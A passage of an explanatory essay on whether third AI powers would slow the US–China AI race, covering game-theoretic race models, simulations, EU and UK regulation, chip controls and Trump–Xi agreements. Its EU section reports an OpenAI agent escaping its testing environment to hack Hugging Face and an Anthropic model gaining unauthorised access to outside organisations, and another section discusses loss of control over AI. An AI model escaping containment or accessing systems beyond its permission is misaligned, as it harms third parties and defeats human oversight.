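Most newer models still have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two powers and suggests that its main result would hold for more, but leaves the proof to later work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) analyzes when two countries would accept a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and also leaves cases with more countries to later work.

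In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. That month Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, worked out when two firms interested only in profit would slow down without a government forcing them. In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while a safety limit rises at a fixed speed g. Once the more advanced firm passes the limit, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

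A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on the *hazard*, roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time while the firms race.

| Hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not a permanent race |

Neither firm is hostile to the other, yet they may race even when both would be better off going slowly. In the middle range, each firm will race if it expects the other to and hold back otherwise. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

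Adding a third firm to the calculation gives a result more favourable to Deutsch and Singer's argument. Suppose α is 2, β is 0.5 and g is 0.5, and the hazard is constant above the safety limit. Two firms can sustain a slow pace once the hazard reaches 0.75. If a third equal firm reduces its rivals' profits as much as the second does, the lower limit falls to (1 − g)(α − 2β), or 0.5, so restraint is possible in more cases. The three firms have less to gain by racing together because each one's progress reduces the profits of two others. Restraint still isn't guaranteed, because the upper limit stays at 1 and a race can sustain itself wherever it could before.

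An agreement to go slowly depends on the firms noticing quickly when one of them speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh found that such an agreement is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models for a while, because a cheat can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Deutsch and Singer expected a government with more rivals to react less to each one, which would have a similar effect, because every party to the agreement must watch the others closely and react at once. On this point the model supports Waltz, who feared that governments with many powers to watch would respond too late.

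*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of competitors, but its players were language models. In each round of the game, a company moves one step by developing safely or one and a half steps by taking risks. The company furthest ahead at the end wins 100 points, but the more often it has taken risks, the more likely it is to lose everything. Companies also receive a smaller payoff each round, which falls as competitors are added. If all the companies develop safely, each earns 1 point a round when there are two, but loses 0.2 points when there are five.

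In games with three to five players, risk-taking did not rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between language models. Pham and colleagues describe the results as exploratory, and found that models that remembered the rules well could still lose track of the game. The players also faced no shared disaster, since only a winner could lose its earnings. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how governments would behave.

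### The least cautious racer

These models leave out some of the dangers of a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival may get there first, the competition may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI. The paper doesn't calculate the effect of extra racers, but its reasoning suggests that they could increase all three dangers.

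Only one racer can come first, so each of two equal racers has a 50% chance of losing, and each of five has an 80% chance. As for war, Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would lightly attack the other's data centres, since both have nuclear weapons, but they don't rule out an attack. A third racer without nuclear weapons would be an easier target.

If an AI could escape human control, the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of releasing an AI that nobody can control. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% with two developers, 14% with three and 23% with five. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Some of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. But counting projects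 exaggerates the danger if only a few have enough computing power to build such a system.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence at all. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. They think much of the talk of a race comes from American companies and officials and could push China into one. If they are right, models that start with two committed racers take as given a situation that governments should be trying to prevent.

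### Forty-three simulated races

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, four or more teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

The extra players usually didn't stay independent. American companies sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. Players found it hard to cooperate and usually managed it only when a government stepped in.

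These are the impressions of three people who ran the games, not counts of how often each thing happened. The designers also set out to show players the risks of a race, so it isn't surprising that players raced. The games are most useful as an example of how a contest with many players can turn into one between two blocs. However, most of the extra players were companies, which could side with an obvious home government. India or the UAE would have no such obvious side.

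### When would another competitor help?

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* can produce the result Deutsch and Singer hoped for if enmity falls as the number of teams grows. When no team knows anyone's capability, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by the enmity between them. Adding a third team therefore leaves the risk unchanged if enmity falls by a third, and lowers it if enmity falls further. Enmity would fall by half if each team divided a fixed amount equally among its rivals, as governments divide their attention in Deutsch and Singer's argument. With μ at 1 and enmity starting at 1, the risk would then fall from 50% with two teams to 33% with three and 20% with five.

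There is little reason to expect enmity to divide up in this way. In the model, enmity measures how much a team minds losing, and a government that loses a decisive race to one of four rivals is no better off than one that loses to its only rival. A newcomer would reduce enmity only if it made losing less harmful, perhaps by helping to guarantee that the losers could still use the winner's AI. Other governments have reason to doubt such guarantees after Washington cut off foreign access to two American models in June 2026.

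A capable newcomer will usually do harm if there is one large prize, any developer can cause a disaster, and enmity does not fall. It might still help if its progress reduces what everyone gains from racing and all the competitors can watch one another closely. If only the most advanced AI is dangerous and the newcomer is far behind, it makes almost no difference. The EU, the UK, India and the Gulf states are closest to this last case, so any effect they have on the two leaders' pace is more likely to come from what they buy, sell or negotiate than from the AI they build.

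## Would several AI powers slow the US–China race in practice?

Having several AI powers would probably not slow the US–China race much, judging by the events of 2025 and 2026. The United States and China each kept their AI policy focused on the other even as programmes elsewhere grew. Third countries sometimes changed what a leading company did, but they mostly used their bargaining power to get more AI. The clearest steps towards restraint came from direct talks between Washington and Beijing, which included no promise to slow down.

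### Where does the attention go?

If the attention argument holds for AI, American policy should have focused less on China as other countries started their own AI programmes. By the summer of 2025, the EU, the UK, India and the Gulf states all had large programmes. That July, the Trump administration published an AI strategy titled *Winning the Race*. Its aims included countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later, Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese plan for global AI governance.

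The language was no softer a year later. The Associated Press's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) quotes President Trump saying in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, reports that in November Treasury secretary Scott Bessent called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

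Chinese officials talk less openly about a race, but American export controls shape much of what they do. The best chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence in 2026 was Nvidia's H200. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own. According to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Communist Party had restricted purchases, and reportedly no H200s had reached China by May. China's government is clearly paying attention to the United States if it gives up good chips now to need fewer American ones later.

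Speeches and strategy titles are a crude measure of attention, and officials may cite China to win money for projects they want anyway. But the two presidents described their priorities in much the same way in May 2026, when they agreed that the US–China relationship was the most important bilateral relationship in the world, according to Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai.

The best-known case of a leading AI power paying attention to another country's AI is China's response to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by DeepMind in London. AlphaGo beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, in China in May 2017, and the Chinese government issued its national AI plan less than two months later. The plan was already in preparation before the match, so AlphaGo at most encouraged it. Google already owned DeepMind, so Chinese officials had little reason to see the program as a sign of British power,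 and it may have drawn more of their attention to the United States.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is another test of the attention argument, although Iran isn't an AI power. It took up a great deal of the American government's time, and the May summit publicly dealt much more with Iran, trade and Taiwan than with AI. But the war also gave the United States and China new reasons to watch each other. CSIS notes that Chinese-linked firms reportedly used AI to sell information about American forces, and it expects Beijing to study how the United States used cyber and space systems in the fighting.

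In November, Trump and Xi Jinping spent more than an hour with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen discussing nuclear arms and Ukraine, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. A third power can take up a president's limited time, but the officials who write chip rules can keep working while the president negotiates.

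Much of the race doesn't depend on governments' attention. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other for customers and investors, and would still do so if Washington lost interest in China. Government attention matters more for export controls, permission to build data centres and the chances of an agreement to slow down.

### Europe's power to inspect and fine

The European Union has unusually strong legal powers over AI companies based elsewhere. Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine the companies that make them. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of yearly sales.

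The first enforcement test began with two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews reporting, says the Commission's AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and demanded more information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

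By early December both companies had replied, and the Commission was considering formal investigations. It had obtained information the companies had not volunteered, but it had not fined them or restricted their models. Its authority is also disputed. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover this kind of case because it exempts research.

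In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI had changed its product for a market much smaller than the EU, but the order concerned privacy and didn't stop the company from developing its next model.

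A company can also respond by launching late, or not at all, where the rules are stricter. In 2024 Meta found the EU's rules unpredictable, so it withheld its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU and released them elsewhere. A regulator slows the race only if its rules apply before a company trains a model or releases it anywhere, and if the company can't afford to give up the market.

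The fine may be too small to have this effect. A company with $50 billion in yearly sales would pay at most $1.5 billion. If its managers expected to earn $3 billion by releasing a model a few months sooner, they might treat the fine as a business expense. Losing the whole EU market would be a much stronger deterrent, though it would also deprive European businesses of the product.

Strict enforcement could also affect the two leaders unequally. The first companies to face questions were both American, and Chinese open-weight models are harder to keep out because people can download them. If Europe slowed only the American laboratories, China would catch up, and in the standard contest model rivals try harder when they are closer together. Washington would also have a stronger reason to oppose the European rules.

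### Testers, chip machines and Gulf money

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to stop the release of an AI model, but it can offer companies expert testing, and they have sometimes acted on the results. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had fixed weaknesses in their safeguards that the institute and its American counterpart had found.

Here a middle power changed a leading company's conduct, but that doesn't show that the company slowed down. If the tests are quick and the fixes are easy, a company may release its model on the planned date with better protection. That would still be valuable, since AI racing matters mainly because it makes AI less safe. A serious disagreement would be a harder test of the institute's influence, because the company could ignore its advice or refuse it access to the next model.

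Outside testers could help more if the United States and China ever agreed to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh found that such agreements are harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models. An inspector trusted by both sides could make hiding them harder. The British institute can examine any Chinese model that is free to download, but it would need Beijing's consent to examine an unreleased one, and Beijing may not trust a close American ally with it.

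The Dutch government has used its power over chip equipment to much greater effect. It has never allowed ASML to ship its best lithography machines to China, which makes it much harder for Chinese companies to produce the most advanced chips. A third country has therefore slowed one of the two racers, probably by years. But the Netherlands acted under American pressure, and the restriction helped the country that was already ahead.

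Chip controls also gave China a stronger reason to develop its own chips and chipmaking machines. In the contest model, a wider gap makes both rivals try less hard because the outcome is less in doubt. China has instead spent heavily to catch up. This better fits Stafford and colleagues' *frustrated laggard*, which is behind but still thinks it can win. The controls may therefore have reduced what China can do without making it more cautious.

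The Gulf states' influence on American policy has increased the amount of computing power. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries, including the UAE, could import. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, the same week that the president toured the Gulf and the US and the UAE unveiled the giant campus in Abu Dhabi. American chip companies had also lobbied hard against the rule, so Gulf influence may not have been the only cause. Chatham House's view that the UAE dealt with Washington from a position of strength is plausible, but the UAE used that strength to obtain chips.

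Gulf money has also gone into data centres in the United States. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was a founding investor in Stargate. An investor this large could, in principle, insist on safety conditions. But it also wants a return, and a company that disliked the conditions could look for money elsewhere.

| Third party | What it has changed | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| EU and its members | Product features, launch dates and disclosure | Small so far |
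| UK | Some companies' safeguards | Safer releases, with no clear change in speed |
| Netherlands | China's access to chipmaking machines | Slower Chinese chipmaking and more spending on alternatives |
| Gulf states | Possibly American limits on chip exports | More computing power |

### Can third countries make the race faster?

Kyle Chan of Brookings calls the countries between the United States and China "swing countries" and thinks the rivalry gives them bargaining power. A country that both sides want can ask each for chips, investment and training. This benefits its government, but each offer can also prompt a bigger one from the other side.

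Kazakhstan has attracted money from both the United States and China. It has cheap electricity, while data centres in the United States have become politically contentious, as the Associated Press notes. Local opposition is one of the few things that can slow the construction of American AI infrastructure, and companies can avoid it by building abroad. Kazakhstan could therefore speed up the race by hosting data centres, even without building a leading model of its own.

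Third countries can add to China's capacity as well. Chinese companies have rented computing power from data centres abroad that contain chips they can't import. These data centres give American chipmakers, Chinese customers and the host country a shared interest, which is close to what Deutsch and Singer had in mind, but they also help China keep up as the weaker racer. Washington chose to cut this tie in November 2026, when the Commerce Department's new restrictions covered this kind of remote access.

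New national programmes are less likely to create serious competitors, at least in the near term. Winter-Levy and colleagues describe some governments that want to build their own models and others that would pool money to build advanced models and hardware together. Most would start with American-designed chips, and their orders would help pay for the next generation of chips, which the American laboratories would also use.

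These orders could slow the leaders when chips are scarce, because each chip that goes to a public data centre in Bristol or Bengaluru is unavailable to OpenAI or Google. The EU's five planned sites would need about 500,000 chips, enough to matter in a tight market. But the effect would fade as chip factories expanded, and a supplier that favoured its largest customers might make the Europeans wait instead.

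### The American and Chinese cases

The US government wants its partners to commit to one side because it regards AI supply chains as a security matter. Export controls work only if other suppliers and hosts follow them, since one country with a large data centre can rent China the computing power that others refuse to sell. American officials and companies also accuse Chinese developers of large-scale *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the draft pick-a-side letter was meant to make clear that partners "can't have it both ways".

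The US government also objects to giving international bodies power over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue with China but rejects what he calls "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On this view, American leadership is a safeguard, and rules that bind the United States could help a less trustworthy rival overtake it.

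The Chinese government presents its position as a defence of other countries' right to benefit from AI. Its embassy in Washington told the Associated Press that "AI should not be owned by major countries" and that the two leaders should combine their strengths instead of guarding against each other. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards.

The Chinese press makes a more economic case. Qi and Yin, writing in the Global Times, quote Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies, who says countries need room to make their own choices and American pressure could create two sets of standards and two markets. Another Chinese analyst, Hu Qimu, argues that the two economies complement each other because American algorithms need industries where they can make money, and China has a vast manufacturing sector. Qi and Yin also point to Apple, which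 has reportedly tested Chinese memory chips during a severe shortage, although the Trump administration doesn't want it to buy them.

China's case for multipolarity differs from Deutsch and Singer's. Li and Hu expect a more open world to spread AI faster and more cheaply, but they don't argue that it would make the leaders slow down. Cheaper AI in more countries could easily increase the demand for better models.

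### What could middle powers do together?

Brookings hopes that middle powers can collectively "preserve meaningful technological agency", which would mean keeping a real choice between American and Chinese technology. Greater independence would help Deutsch and Singer's mechanisms work, but it is a different goal from slowing the race.

Coordination could turn several weak threats into a strong one. Suppose an AI company earns 60% of its sales at home and 10% in each of four middle powers. An extra safety test before any release, anywhere, would cost it 15% of its sales. If one middle power demands the test as a condition of entry, the company loses less by leaving that market, which costs it 10%. If two demand it, leaving both markets would cost 20%, so the company loses less by accepting the test.

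The same arithmetic shows why such a coalition is fragile. If only two countries make the demand and one drops out, the other's threat no longer works. Washington could offer better access to chips or models to whichever country leaves first, and the June 2026 cut-off showed how much it can withhold. A coalition of all four would be safer, since it could lose two members and still succeed.

Winter-Levy and colleagues' four scenarios help explain when middle powers could make such threats. The scenarios depend on how fast the best AI improves and on the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. Their paper is about how middle powers can protect themselves, but the same two variables affect how much those countries could pressure the leaders, as the last column suggests.

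| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Middle powers' likely hold over the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Weakest, except for countries with a chokepoint |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Time to organise, but refusing the best AI is costly |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Refusal is affordable, but there is little time to organise |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Strongest |

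If cheap models are nearly as good as the best ones, a country can turn a leading company away. If progress is slow, governments have time to agree on what to demand. So middle powers have the most leverage when the race is least alarming. They have less when it is most dangerous, because that is when they need the leaders' AI most and have the least time to act together.

Chokepoints are the exception, and Winter-Levy and colleagues think they are valuable in almost every future. They cite Taiwan's bet on semiconductors in the early 1980s, which paid off decades later. But they recommend chokepoints mainly to ensure that the United States keeps sharing its best systems. A government that threatens to withhold a crucial component can't easily demand both access to the newest model and slower work on that model.

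The columnist Gideon Rachman is much less hopeful than Brookings. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Vashistha similarly argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments control it.

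The record so far fits these doubts better than it fits the hope. The EU, the UK, India and the UAE have all joined the American coalition, and each has sought its own deals with American companies. They could still agree on a common test or reporting rule, but they would first have to want the leaders to slow down, and most of them are trying to speed up their own use of AI.

### What did Trump and Xi agree?

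Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and a fourth meeting was due in Miami in mid-December. Their agreements on AI became more specific but still lacked important details.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China announced a dialogue; the United States made no similar statement | When it would begin |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | What counts as an incident |
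| Shenzhen, November | An understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI | How it would work |

The May meeting produced the least. Trump and Xi signed nothing, though Trump told reporters they had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. He also said they had talked about Nvidia's H200 chips, but his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there had been no discussion of chip export controls.

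The two governments created new boards in May to manage their economic relations. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that regular contact can reduce miscalculation and let each side complain before a dispute escalates. But it calls the boards "a management device", because the talks on trade in non-sensitive goods leave out AI, advanced chips and military technology. The two countries were therefore strengthening ties where cooperation was already easiest.

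In September the two sides agreed on the incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent later said the dialogue would include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

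The November understanding is known largely from Bessent, who said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. It is similar to, but broader than, a 2024 agreement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) describes Xi's position more generally, as a call to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

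ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states that the dialogue commits neither country to slower development, and Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. The new chip restrictions came out the same week as the summit, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected them to test the improvement in relations.

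Waltz expected two dominant powers to watch each other closely and learn to avoid a great war, but also to overreact to each other's strength. The US and China fit this pattern in 2026, when their governments worked to prevent accidents and misunderstandings while still trying to outdo each other. Watching each other closely seems to have encouraged both the caution and the competition.

The two leaders also dealt with each other directly. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global AI regulation in front of the other Pacific leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China has pressed for international rules, but it also made its agreements on incidents and military AI only with Washington.

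Third countries may still have had some indirect influence. China is courting governments that want safe and affordable AI, which gives Xi a reason to call for safeguards in public. But Beijing also has a more immediate motive. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, one contributor describes Chinese fears that American companies will develop powerful cyberattack tools and deny China access to them, leaving its telecoms and other infrastructure exposed. Those fears would give China a reason to want an incident channel with the United States even without other AI powers.
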